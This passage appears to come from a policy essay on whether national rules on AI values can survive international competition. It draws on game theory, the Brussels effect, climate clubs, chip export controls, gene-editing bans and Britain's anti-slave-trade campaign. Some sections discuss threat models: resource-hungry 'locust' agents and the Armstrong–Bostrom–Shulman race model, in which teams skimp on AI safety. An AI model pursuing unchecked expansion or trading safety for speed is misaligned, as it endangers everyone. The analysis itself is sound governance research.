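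Cooperation is much harder to sustain if cheating is hard to see. If a country can cheat for five years before the other notices, *d* has to be at least 0.80, and a government that expects to lose power soon may well not care that much about the future. Anyone can test a public chatbot for flattery, so a breach would be noticed quickly, but nobody outside a rival's army can test its targeting software. Retaliation also works poorly when there are many countries, because a government that drops its own rule to punish one cheat also hurts the countries that kept their word.

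Several people who replied to Millidge's transcript accepted that AI systems would cooperate but doubted that this would help anyone. One wrote that corporations already have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful, but that a world of only corporations would be dead. Another distinguished caring about a friend from finding friendliness useful, because someone who only finds it useful will turn on the friend once it stops being useful. A third pointed out that people have cooperated mostly with others of similar power and have treated other animals rather badly. Someone defending the talk conceded that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that the resulting cooperation might exclude humans.

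In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) also sees competition often shifting towards cooperation, in multicellular organisms as well as human societies, but leaves open whether competition or a single governing structure will determine the future.

For a legislature this decade, Millidge's argument gives good support to rules that make AI systems trustworthy to the people who choose and pay for them. It gives much less support to rules that protect people who can't easily switch systems, such as children, or third parties who never chose the system. Legislators most often write such rules to protect these two groups.

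### Paying the price indefinitely

Countries wealthy enough to bear a competitive disadvantage may keep a rule on AI values even if it puts them at one. Assadi cites researcher Ben Garfinkel's analysis of how prosperity affects conflict. A wealthy neighbour is more tempting to rob, but a wealthy country values each additional dollar less. Garfinkel argues from empirical evidence that as people grow richer, they become satisfied quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal.

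The same reasoning applies to rules on AI values. A rule that costs $100 per person takes 5 percent of income in a country where people earn $2,000 a year, but only about 0.13 percent where they earn $80,000, so people in the richer country will barely notice it. Assadi cautions that this pattern of satisfaction reflects present-day human psychology, which could change. It also may not describe the people who make the decisions, since a company's shareholders or a military's general staff can want more almost without limit.

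A wealthy country can most easily keep a costly rule when the cost stays about the same from year to year. If the rule also slows growth, the country falls further behind its competitors each year, and keeping the rule is safe only if being behind isn't dangerous. It wouldn't be dangerous if defenders had a strong advantage over attackers, and states come closer to having that advantage than companies do. A company that falls too far behind goes bankrupt, but outright conquest has been rare since 1945, and many countries with small economies and weak armies still make their own laws.

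A government can protect its rules from market competition fairly well, but not completely. It can fine a foreign chatbot company or block its service, but it has much more trouble controlling an open-weight model that a resident has already downloaded. Wealth and ordinary police powers may still be enough to sustain a law that aims only to protect people at home, for as long as voters care about it. This is probably the most useful of the arguments to a legislature this decade, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about galaxies or superintelligence.

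### Cloning and gene editing

Rules can also spread without anyone forcing governments to adopt them. Assadi notes that a group whose members all share a goal does not, strictly speaking, have a collective action problem. He suggests that preferences might converge because many political disagreements are really about facts. Laws on human reproduction are the most encouraging precedent.

After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, governments quickly came out against cloning people. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. Hardly any government defended the practice, but the negotiations failed because the United States and others wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for research as well. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding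 declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Roughly seventy countries have nevertheless banned reproductive cloning on their own.

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way the child can pass on, follows much the same pattern. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues in *The CRISPR Journal* found relevant policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five of them prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of those with possible exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it.

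These prohibitions take different legal forms. German law punishes either practice with up to five years in prison. About thirty European states have ratified a 1997 convention that bars heritable changes to the genome. Germany and the United Kingdom have not, though both have strict laws of their own. The United States has no federal statute against either practice, but since 2015 Congress has repeatedly attached a clause to its spending bills that stops the drug regulator from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. China relied on health ministry rules from 2003 that barred the practice but carried no criminal penalty of their own.

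In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues. China then changed its criminal code, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo has faced up to seven years in prison.

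The ban did not prevent the births, and the public learned of them only afterwards. But no government relaxed its rule to keep up with China, and China tightened its own. The case shows that a prohibition can survive a conspicuous violation with no world authority to punish it, provided the government with power over the offender agrees with the prohibition.

The gene-editing bans are weaker evidence about competition, because they rarely faced strong competitive pressure. A country that allowed gene editing would have gained some business for its fertility clinics and perhaps some prestige. It would then have waited about twenty years for the children to grow up, with no good evidence that they would be healthier or more capable than anyone else. Even He Jiankui's experiment offered little medical benefit, since doctors already had ways to keep a father with HIV from infecting his children.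 In the payoff tables, the rule's benefit at home was large and the business lost by keeping it was close to zero.

Some people who did want something the rules forbade went abroad for it. In 2016 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy conceived with mitochondrial DNA from a third person. American regulators had not allowed the procedure, and Zhang's team had carried out the embryo transfer in Mexico. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company researching embryo editing, had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries whose prohibition allows exceptions. If editing ever offers parents a large and reliable advantage, the bans will come under more pressure than they have so far.

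Some rules on AI values probably resemble these bans. Hardly any company makes money from a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, and people nearly everywhere are horrified by it, so laws against it could spread without a treaty. Laws against flattery may not spread as easily, because flattery makes money.

### Races and handicaps

In the July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that good values can succeed in unrestrained competition. Carlsmith thinks writers on the subject, including Alexander, have confused two problems. One is the collective action problem, for which the standard example is an arms race. The other is that good values are a handicap, so those who lack them win and are happy with the result.

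Coordination can end an arms race when all the parties want it to end. They still have to trust one another, which is hard, but Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make commitments more credible. Coordination fails against a party that wants the race to continue. Carlsmith's example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to travel 1 percent faster to the next. An AI system that wanted to turn the galaxy into paper clips would sign an agreement against this because it needs the galaxy afterwards, but a locust would have no reason to sign.

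In the first payoff table, an agreement to keep the rule raises each country's payoff from 1 to 3. Suppose instead that country B prefers a world without the rule and gets 6 when both countries drop it. An agreement would still raise A's payoff by 2, but it would lower B's by 3. A can't compensate B without losing more than it gains. Better trust or inspection won't help, because B understands the offer and doesn't want it.

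The locust is also a problem for Shulman's argument. Shulman expected the patient civilisation to burn some resources for speed whenever that left more for happy lives in the end, and to stop doing so as the reachable universe filled up. If keeping up with a locust uses nearly all its resources, the patient civilisation will have little left for those lives.

Carlsmith also lists handicaps that are closer to ordinary politics. Good actors may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. They may have frail people to protect, and they may stop to think about whether a strategy is cruel when a rival doesn't. They may also put effort into making sure their successors share their values. These are all content costs, and several are what legislators are trying to achieve with rules on AI values. When someone in the audience suggested that markets reward goodness, Carlsmith answered that markets satisfy the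 preferences of whoever has money, which helps only if those preferences are good.

Carlsmith's remedy is to prevent such competitors from arising or becoming powerful, for instance by forbidding anyone to create agents with locust-like values or by limiting growth and military build-up. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him, but still thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of such prevention. Doing this on a world scale comes close to requiring an enforcer.

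Carlsmith makes two concessions that weaken the argument. The first is that it is a little unfair to search every possible set of values for one that beats ours, because the competitors we meet may not include it. The second is that competitiveness depends on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. A country whose AI systems never deceive anyone may lose some negotiations and still be the partner others prefer for long contracts.

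Before proposing an agreement, legislators need to know whether a rival objects to the rule itself or would accept it if its competitors did too. Washington and Beijing might both prefer that chatbots not manipulate children, and if so, each is mainly worried about going first. But they disagree on whether chatbots should be neutral about the Chinese Communist Party, and diplomacy won't turn that disagreement into an arms race that both want to end.

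### If defence is easier than attack

A handicap does little harm if the stronger side can't take anything from the weaker one. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence will dominate in space at about 80 percent, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would therefore lose only about 20 percent of the value of the future. If defence dominates, good civilisations would keep what they had settled, and the locusts would get only the rest.

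The same reader thought serious precautions would be necessary until people knew whether defence would dominate. Even if it did, the reader warned, someone might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would spread from a single point and destroy everything in its path, and a race to launch the first spacecraft might favour those who stop to think least. Carlsmith is surprised at how confidently people predict the outcome of wars in space, and points out that if attack is easier than defence, peaceful civilisations will have to build weapons for as long as the locusts do.

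A country can keep a rule on AI values that puts it at a disadvantage, as long as its rivals' lead doesn't let them disable its weapons, take over its networks or dictate its laws. Nuclear deterrence and distance have protected the major powers fairly well so far. If a lead of a year or two in AI could overcome those defences, even a rich and determined country would have reason to exempt its armed forces from such a rule, as the United States has already done.

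## The case that a leading power or a coalition is enough

A country that controls something its rivals need can penalize them for dropping a rule. In the first payoff table, a country gains 1 by dropping the rule whatever its rival does, so a penalty greater than 1 would persuade it to keep the rule. The rival gets 3 when both countries keep the rule and 1 when both drop it, so it benefits from enforcing the rule as long as doing so reduces its own payoff by less than 2. People who think a leading power or a coalition can sustain a values rule are assuming that real governments can impose a large enough penalty without losing more than they gain.

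Sometimes a leading power doesn't have to punish other governments at all, because companies carry its rule abroad for their own convenience.

### Rules that travel with products

California began regulating car exhaust in the 1960s, and Congress let the state keep stricter standards than the rest of the country. Carmakers built cleaner cars to keep selling there, and other states later adopted California's standards. The political scientist David Vogel named this the *California effect* in *Trading Up* (1995). German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for California had little to fear from stricter rules at home, and Germany pressed for such rules in Europe.

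In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford described the same process on a larger scale and called it the *Brussels effect*. One large market's rules spread because firms find it cheapest to follow them everywhere. Bradford gave five conditions for this to happen. The jurisdiction needs a large market, officials able to enforce its rules, and a willingness to make those rules strict. It also has to regulate something that can't easily move away, and firms must find it costly to make a separate version for each market.

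In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's ideas to the European Union's AI Act while it was still a draft. They expected parts of it to spread in two ways. Companies might also follow the European rules in products they sold elsewhere, and other governments might copy the law because they admired it or because their exporters already complied with it.

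A values rule meets some of Bradford's conditions better than others. The European market is large, but its size has not always been enough to make companies release their products there. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) report in *AI regulation* that Apple and Meta chose not to release their latest AI models in Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. A single American state has less leverage because its market is much smaller. Enforcement is fairly easy for public chatbots, but the law has to define flattery clearly enough to support a fine.

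A company can sell one product everywhere by meeting the strictest standard, as long as that product is also legal under the looser ones. This works for low-emission cars, and much the same is true of a chatbot that never flatters teenagers. But a chatbot that upholds "core socialist values" for Chinese regulators would probably fail the ideological neutrality test that US federal agencies have to apply. Neither requirement is stricter than the other, so a company that wants both customers needs two versions. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that China's rules would spread through companies' products, partly because many firms already made separate products for the Chinese market.

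Most users won't move abroad to escape a rule. Siegmann and Anderljung compare them to diners, who don't emigrate when restaurants raise their prices. Europeans couldn't avoid the draft act by buying from abroad either, because it covered imports. Business customers can move some of their operations, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Even so, a values rule generally meets this condition, though it meets the last one much less easily.

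### One model or several

A company will sell a single version of its model worldwide if making a second would cost more than the revenue it loses by following the rule abroad. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it has 100 million users outside the regulated market, and following the rule there would reduce its revenue by $3 per user a year, or $300 million in total. If it can make a second version for $20 million a year by adjusting a finished model, it will sell two versions. If it would have to train another model from scratch for $1 billion a year, it will sell one.

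Siegmann and Anderljung call the split between a product's regional versions a fork, and ask how early in development it has to happen. A requirement to use less biased training data forces an early fork, because the developer has to collect different data and perhaps retrain the model. A late fork costs the developer little. For example, in 2019 Tesla used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company can also tell European users that they are talking to a machine by adding a line of text to the screen.

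Most rules on AI values so far allow a late fork, meaning that a developer can make a separate version for the regulated market after the main training is finished. It can usually make a chatbot less flattering through *fine-tuning* (a short round of extra training on a finished model), or by changing its standing instructions or filtering its answers. It can then show that version only to users whose internet addresses place them in the regulated market. Siegmann and Anderljung expected sorting users by location to be cheap unless regulators punished every mistake. A law about a system's ultimate goals, rather than what it says to customers, might force an earlier fork, but legislators have written few such laws.

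The $3 in the example is mostly content cost. If that cost were zero, the company would have no reason to make a second version, and the rule would spread. A Brussels effect therefore works best for values rules that cost companies little, and competition threatens those rules least anyway. When flattery is very profitable, a company will pay for a second version that flatters.

Other pressures can still favour a single version. Customers and employees may object to a double standard, as when critics attacked Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some poorer countries. When a few large companies dominate a market, they can all adopt the same standard without losing ground to one another. Google and Facebook, for example, applied a European code of conduct on hate speech worldwide.

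Siegmann and Anderljung expected rules about values to spread only modestly. They thought the act would most likely spread through products it classed as high-risk, such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and through requirements like record-keeping and cybersecurity. The draft's ban on "subliminal techniques" was closer to a values rule, and they gave it only a small chance of changing how companies designed recommendation systems outside Europe. They looked for evidence from a 2018 California law that required large websites to disclose their bots, but nobody had published an evaluation of whether the law had spread.

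### Why rival governments may not go along

Lancieri and colleagues are more pessimistic about AI rules in general. They model regulation as a game. A government makes a rule, and companies comply, evade it or leave. The government then decides whether to extend its law to conduct abroad. Other governments make the same choices, and some welcome companies that want to escape regulation. The game can end in four ways.

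| Outcome | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many local rules | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Differences between rules are costly, and governments can agree to reduce them | Merger review |
| Brussels effect | Companies want one product for all markets, and no other government insists on a different one | Apple's USB-C charging port |
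| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever it costs | Online content rules |

Apple could have kept its old charging port outside Europe after the EU required USB-C, but it changed iPhones everywhere. Other governments had no strong opinion about charging ports. Lancieri and colleagues argue that governments care much more about AI because they see leadership in it as vital to national security and independence, and that they will accept worse or more expensive AI systems to keep control of them. Lancieri and colleagues therefore expect a fragmented world with occasional cooperation among friendly countries, rather than general harmony or a Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide. They think a broad consensus that AI threatens humanity could change this.

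In a later summary, Lancieri and colleagues cite President Trump's executive order of January 2025 as a sign of fragmentation, since it cancelled safety measures and invited companies to a more permissive market. The order shows a major government refusing to follow Europe, but it is weaker evidence about narrow rules. The US government wants American companies to lead in AI, but it has no obvious national interest in chatbots that manipulate Italian children. For a rule against such manipulation, the low cost of making separate versions for different markets is probably a bigger obstacle than hostile governments.

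Even when jurisdictions adopt different rules, a rule can also last in its own market without having any influence elsewhere. Google avoided European copyright liability by scanning books in the United States, and Europeans could still use the service. Doing the work abroad wouldn't avoid a values rule like New York's, which applies to any operator with users in the state.

A foreign army doesn't need European customers, so the EU can't use market access to influence it. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exemptions across its sample, and notes that governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents.

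### Clubs that shut out non-members

If no single market is large enough, several can combine. The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known case for this in a 2015 paper on climate policy. Each country would like the others to cut their emissions while it goes on burning cheap fuel. Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would charge a minimum price for carbon and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, coalitions without penalties were stable only if they cut emissions very little, but fairly small tariffs could hold together a large club that made substantial cuts. A club that demanded a higher carbon price needed a higher tariff.

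The same logic applies to a values rule. Suppose there are ten countries of equal size, and each gains 1 by dropping the rule, as in the first payoff table. Members of a club refuse certain trade with outsiders, and each member's refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.2. An outsider facing six members loses 1.2, which is more than it gains by dropping the rule, so it would do better to join. An outsider facing four loses only 0.8 and stays out. The club therefore needs to reach a critical size before the remaining countries have reason to join. The example leaves out the members' own losses from refusing trade, which would make a small club even harder to start.

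The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked partly this way. It took effect only once at least eleven countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption had joined. Members then stopped importing the chemicals from non-members, and later stopped exporting to them. Richer members set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every country eventually joined.

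The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent, but it had advantages that a coalition with rules on AI values might lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and the United States expected to gain far more from protecting its population against skin cancer than it would spend. Inspectors could also find the banned chemicals inside a refrigerator, though they couldn't tell whether a factory had used them to clean a circuit board, because the finished board contained none. Under the Protocol, members also considered banning such goods, but in 1993 they concluded that a ban wasn't feasible.

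A club for AI would face that problem in a worse form. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would be certified if it enforced laws that met agreed minimum standards. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. But inspecting a shirt would not reveal whether its maker used a forbidden AI system to set prices or negotiate with suppliers. An import ban would work better on AI services themselves, and an export ban on chips would work better still, because chips are physical objects.

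Trager and colleagues modelled their proposal on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. The proposal's most original feature is that a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Violations would then be punished by default unless members acted to prevent it. Under most treaties, members must find the political will to punish each violation, and each prefers to leave that to the others. The proposed organisation could also inspect companies on behalf of small countries that can't afford their own experts.

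Trager and colleagues admit that the stronger version of the agreement could collapse if a key country left. In the ten-country example, a member thinking of leaving a club of eight would face seven others and lose 1.4, so it stays. If a bloc of three leaves together, each of the five remaining members faces only four others. Each would then lose 0.8 by leaving and gain 1, so the remaining members leave too. The departure of a single economy as large as three members could have the same effect.

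The proposal also depends on agreement about what the standards should be. Its examples are licences for developers, large data centres and the most powerful models, which mostly concern who may build AI systems and how safely. Trager and colleagues warn that the major powers' interests diverge more in AI than they did in nuclear power or aviation. These powers might still agree that AI systems must not help anyone make a biological weapon. They are unlikely to agree on political neutrality, so a club could enforce only the values its main members already share. The proposal also leaves out military AI, which Trager and colleagues think needs separate treatment. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with a few major players and using trade to draw in the rest.

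### A state far ahead of its rivals

A sufficiently dominant country might not need a coalition. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) describes a belief common in Washington, which he calls *breakaway dominance*, that whoever wins the technological race will spread its values. Its supporters point to industrial Britain, whose laws, language and institutions spread around the world along with its steam engines. On this view, the United States has little need to think about AI values now, because the winner's power will spread its values.

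Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, doubts that either the United States or China will get far enough ahead. Chinese developers tend to trail American ones by months and spend much less. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. A lead could become much longer if AI systems began improving their successors faster than a rival could copy them, but Drexel considers that unlikely.

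Even a long lead might not spread the leader's values. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned it into a system of surveillance and censorship, sometimes with American companies' help.

Drexel thinks a contest over *encoded values* matters more. In that contest, each country builds its values into AI systems and tries to get the rest of the world to use them. China does this deliberately, while the United States has no comparably clear idea of what democratic AI should do. Drexel fears that cheap Chinese models will win more users than slightly better American ones. If so, the values that spread will be those in the systems people can afford. A values rule that makes a country's exports more expensive or less useful will then defeat its own purpose, though one that makes them more trustworthy could help.

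In Drexel's last model, rivals gradually develop shared controls, as they did with nuclear weapons. Drexel thinks the United States could design such controls to its own advantage. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency and pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries.

### Chips as leverage

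The United States already controls access to the specialised chips that China, its main rival, wants for training advanced AI models. A single Taiwanese company makes most of these chips to American designs. Since November 2023, American exporters have needed a licence to send them to companies headquartered in China, even for use in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that the Commerce Department confirmed this requirement in May 2026.

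The controls have both loosened and tightened during 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips and their equivalents. Officials now consider each application separately. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must show that the total processing power it ships there will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. It must also confirm that the chips won't go to restricted military users, and describe how the buyer will keep such users from accessing them remotely.

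Remote use had been a large gap, because a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in another country without importing any chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Restricting remote access seems to provide real leverage. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* in November 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all such access.

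But none of these conditions requires China to change what its AI systems value. Washington is using the controls to slow China and keep chips from its armed forces. That can still help an American rule on AI values survive, since a country with a longer lead can more easily tolerate a rule that puts it at a disadvantage. To spread the rule, Washington would have to offer chips in exchange for adopting it, and Beijing would have to value the chips more than its freedom to refuse. The United States would then have less to bargain with on trade or military matters. Each restriction also gives China another reason to make its own chips, so the leverage may not last.

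### Britain and the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a strong historical example of a leading power keeping a costly moral rule and imposing it on others. British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and freed the slaves in Britain's colonies in the 1830s. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) dates the campaign's final success to 1867, sixty years after the ban.

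At first the ban failed as supporters of a worldwide enforcer would predict. Other countries took over Britain's share of the slave trade, and traders still shipped an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the ocean per decade from 1811 to 1850. Sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter in the first thirty-five years, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 percent, so the ban still held in Britain but covered a shrinking share of the world's trade.

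Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the effort cost Britain an average of 1.78 percent of its national income a year, more than five times the share that rich countries gave in foreign aid in the late twentieth century. About 5,000 Britons died, mostly of disease. The patrols, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05 percent of national income. Most of the rest was lost business, including 0.55 percent from the slave trade itself and 0.54 percent from lower exports to the West Indies. The items they list add up to 1.95 percent, so the total is approximate. On either figure, enforcing the rule abroad cost Britain far less than following it while competitors didn't.

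Later campaigners for a memorial exaggerated these costs. The historian Alan Lester traces a newspaper figure of £50 billion in today's money to a claim that the West Africa Squadron had used half the navy's budget. Half looks much too high. Archival research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that anti-slavery patrols occupied just over 14 percent of the fleet at their peak around 1850.

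The British navy needed other countries' permission to search their ships in peacetime. In 1817 Britain used threats, cash payments and moral argument to get treaties from Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands. Martinez's *Slave Trade on Trial* describes the courts these treaties created in ports such as Freetown and Havana. Each country appointed a judge, and if the two disagreed, they drew lots to choose an arbitrator from one of the countries. The courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people. But early treaties often let a ship go if it had no slaves on board when the navy caught it. Traders could also switch to the flag of a country that hadn't agreed to searches, often the United States.

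When treaties weren't enough to end the slave trade, Britain used force. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's consent, and within three years Portugal signed a stronger treaty. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and exchanged fire with a fort. Brazil passed its own law against the trade that year and began to enforce it. By 1853 its slave imports had fallen to almost nothing.

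Catching slave ships achieved much less than changing Brazil's policy. The Royal Navy freed nearly 200,000 people, equal to about 6 percent of the estimated 3.2 million taken from West Africa between 1808 and 1863, according to The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships*. Gwee and Tan found that the patrols had only modest direct success and that Brazil's law had a much larger effect, though British pressure helped bring about that law. Kaufmann and Pape, who count that pressure, credit Britain with ending about 80 percent of the trade.

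Britain kept up its campaign against the slave trade because of its domestic politics. Protestants outside the Church of England, who strongly opposed slavery, made up about 21 percent of voters after 1832. The gap between the two main parties was never more than 16 percent of the vote in elections from 1835 to 1857, so neither could safely offend these voters. Gwee and Tan also found that ideology best explained how members of Parliament voted on the patrols. But this commitment had limits. In 1846 Parliament ended the higher duties on foreign sugar, which had been costing consumers at least £5 million a year. Slave-grown sugar became cheaper in Britain and demand for slaves rose in Brazil and Cuba, so British shoppers were helping to fund the trade the navy was trying to stop.

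Historians disagree about whether to call this unilateral action. Kaufmann and Pape stress that Britain bore nearly all the costs and acted against the international norms of its time. Martinez considers the treaties essential, partly because Brazilian politicians came to see their country as the only one outside the system. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the result as one of the first international treaty regimes, backed by military force. All three descriptions are partly right, because Britain supplied most of the ships and money but relied on many other countries for legal authority.

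Britain still could not enforce its rules worldwide, because it could compel only weaker countries and had to wait for France and the United States to change their own policies. It suspended its search agreement with France in 1845 after French protests, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1848, after a revolution. The United States refused to allow searches until 1862, when Abraham Lincoln's government agreed to them during the Civil War.

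A country trying to enforce a values rule for AI would lack some of Britain's advantages. A naval officer could board a ship and find the people in its hold, but an AI model can cross a border as a file. Data centres and chip shipments would be easier to inspect than files. Britain's campaign also took sixty years, a very long time when AI developers release new versions every few months. And China could resist American pressure more easily than Brazil could resist Britain's. If Washington tried to impose a values rule on China, the closest precedent would be 1858, when Britain began searching suspected slave ships off Cuba and gave up after the United States objected.

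## How large a disadvantage a rule can bear

The three views on enforcement differ on four factual questions: how large a disadvantage a values rule brings and whether it grows, whether AI rules have yielded to competition so far, whether earlier rules in other fields did, and whether anyone could safely enforce a worldwide agreement. The size and kind of the disadvantage come first because a jurisdiction that suffers only a small, one-time loss can usually keep its rule whatever its rivals do.

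### A single loss or a yearly one

A values rule has a *level cost* if it takes away a fixed fraction of what a jurisdiction would otherwise have, and a *growth cost* if it makes the jurisdiction grow more slowly than its rivals year after year.

Suppose two blocs start with equal resources. One keeps a values rule, and the other has no such rule and grows faster by *c* a year. After *t* years, the ratio of the first bloc's resources to the second's is e^(−*ct*). The first bloc has a tenth of the total when this ratio falls to 1 to 9, which takes about 2.2/*c* years because the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2.

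| What the rule costs | Bound bloc's share after 10 years | Time for its share to fall from a half to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of growth a year | 47.5% | 220 years |
| 10% of growth a year | 27% | 22 years |
| 100% of growth a year | 0.005% | 2.2 years |
| A single loss of 10% of resources | 47.4% | Never |

Growth losses here are in percentage points, so a bloc that loses 1 percent grows at 2 percent a year when its rival grows at 3. After ten years, that bloc is almost exactly where it would be if it had lost a tenth of its resources at the start. After a hundred years, it has 27 percent of total resources, compared with 47 percent if it had suffered only the single loss.

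Much of the disagreement about enforcement comes from whether people assume a rule imposes a fixed disadvantage or slows growth, and each side reasons correctly from its own assumption. A rich country can bear a fixed disadvantage indefinitely. If a rule slows growth even slightly, the share of the world's AI under that rule eventually becomes negligible unless the competition ends or someone restrains the unbound bloc. How long this takes depends on the size of the growth gap. A legislature that wants a law to work for thirty years can largely ignore a gap of 1 percent, which would leave its bloc with 43 percent of the world's AI at the end of that period. With a gap of 100 percent, it would have little time to respond.

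The same rule can have both kinds of cost. After Britain banned the slave trade, its sugar colonies lost market share as if they had grown about 4.3 percent a year more slowly than their competitors. For Britain as a whole, the campaign against the trade took a small share of national income each year, which was closer to a level cost.

A level cost turns into a growth cost when the lost money would have paid for expansion. If an AI industry doubles every year by reinvesting all its profits, a rule that takes 5 percent of those profits lowers its growth rate by a twentieth. The resulting gap of about 3.5 points a year reduces the bound bloc's share to a tenth in 63 years. In an industry that grew by only 3 percent a year, the same decline would take over 1,400 years. Fast growth therefore makes a given rule much more dangerous to keep, unless outside investors make up the lost profits.

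If the bloc bound by the rule can copy its rival's advances after a fixed delay, the relative gap between them stops widening. For example, a bloc that stays six months behind a rival whose resources double every year keeps about 41 percent of their combined resources.

### When the first to finish takes everything

In a race with one prize, a competitor can lose everything because of a small disadvantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

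The winner's precautions also determine whether the AI works safely. A winner that chose a precaution level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on *enmity*, which also runs from 0 to 1. At zero enmity a team doesn't care who wins, and at full enmity it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

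Armstrong and colleagues worked out what each team would do if it responded as well as possible to the others. The results depend on what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to a case where capability ranges from 0 to 2, so skill matters somewhat more than skimping on safety.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
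|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger, and more teams usually increase it. The effect of information is less obvious. A team that knows nothing about its own or others' capability only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting precautions, and it makes the AI more dangerous in every case where it wins. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster seven times out of ten.

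There are exceptions. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams slightly reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. When neither skill nor enmity matters much, public information can also be safer than private information.

Armstrong and colleagues' scoring rule can be used to estimate how a team would fare if a law bound it but not its rival, a case they did not study. Suppose the law made one of two teams take every precaution while the other took none. The bound team would lose one point from its score, so it would win only if its capability exceeded its rival's by more than 1. If capability ranged from 0 to 2, that would happen one time in eight. If it ranged from 0 to 10, the bound team would win about 40 percent of the time. In a race of this kind, a fixed handicap matters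 less when competitors ordinarily differ more in capability.

They advise lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. This may be especially hard for governments with opposed rules on AI values. If each requires its AI systems to promote principles the other detests, each has more reason to see the other's success as a disaster.

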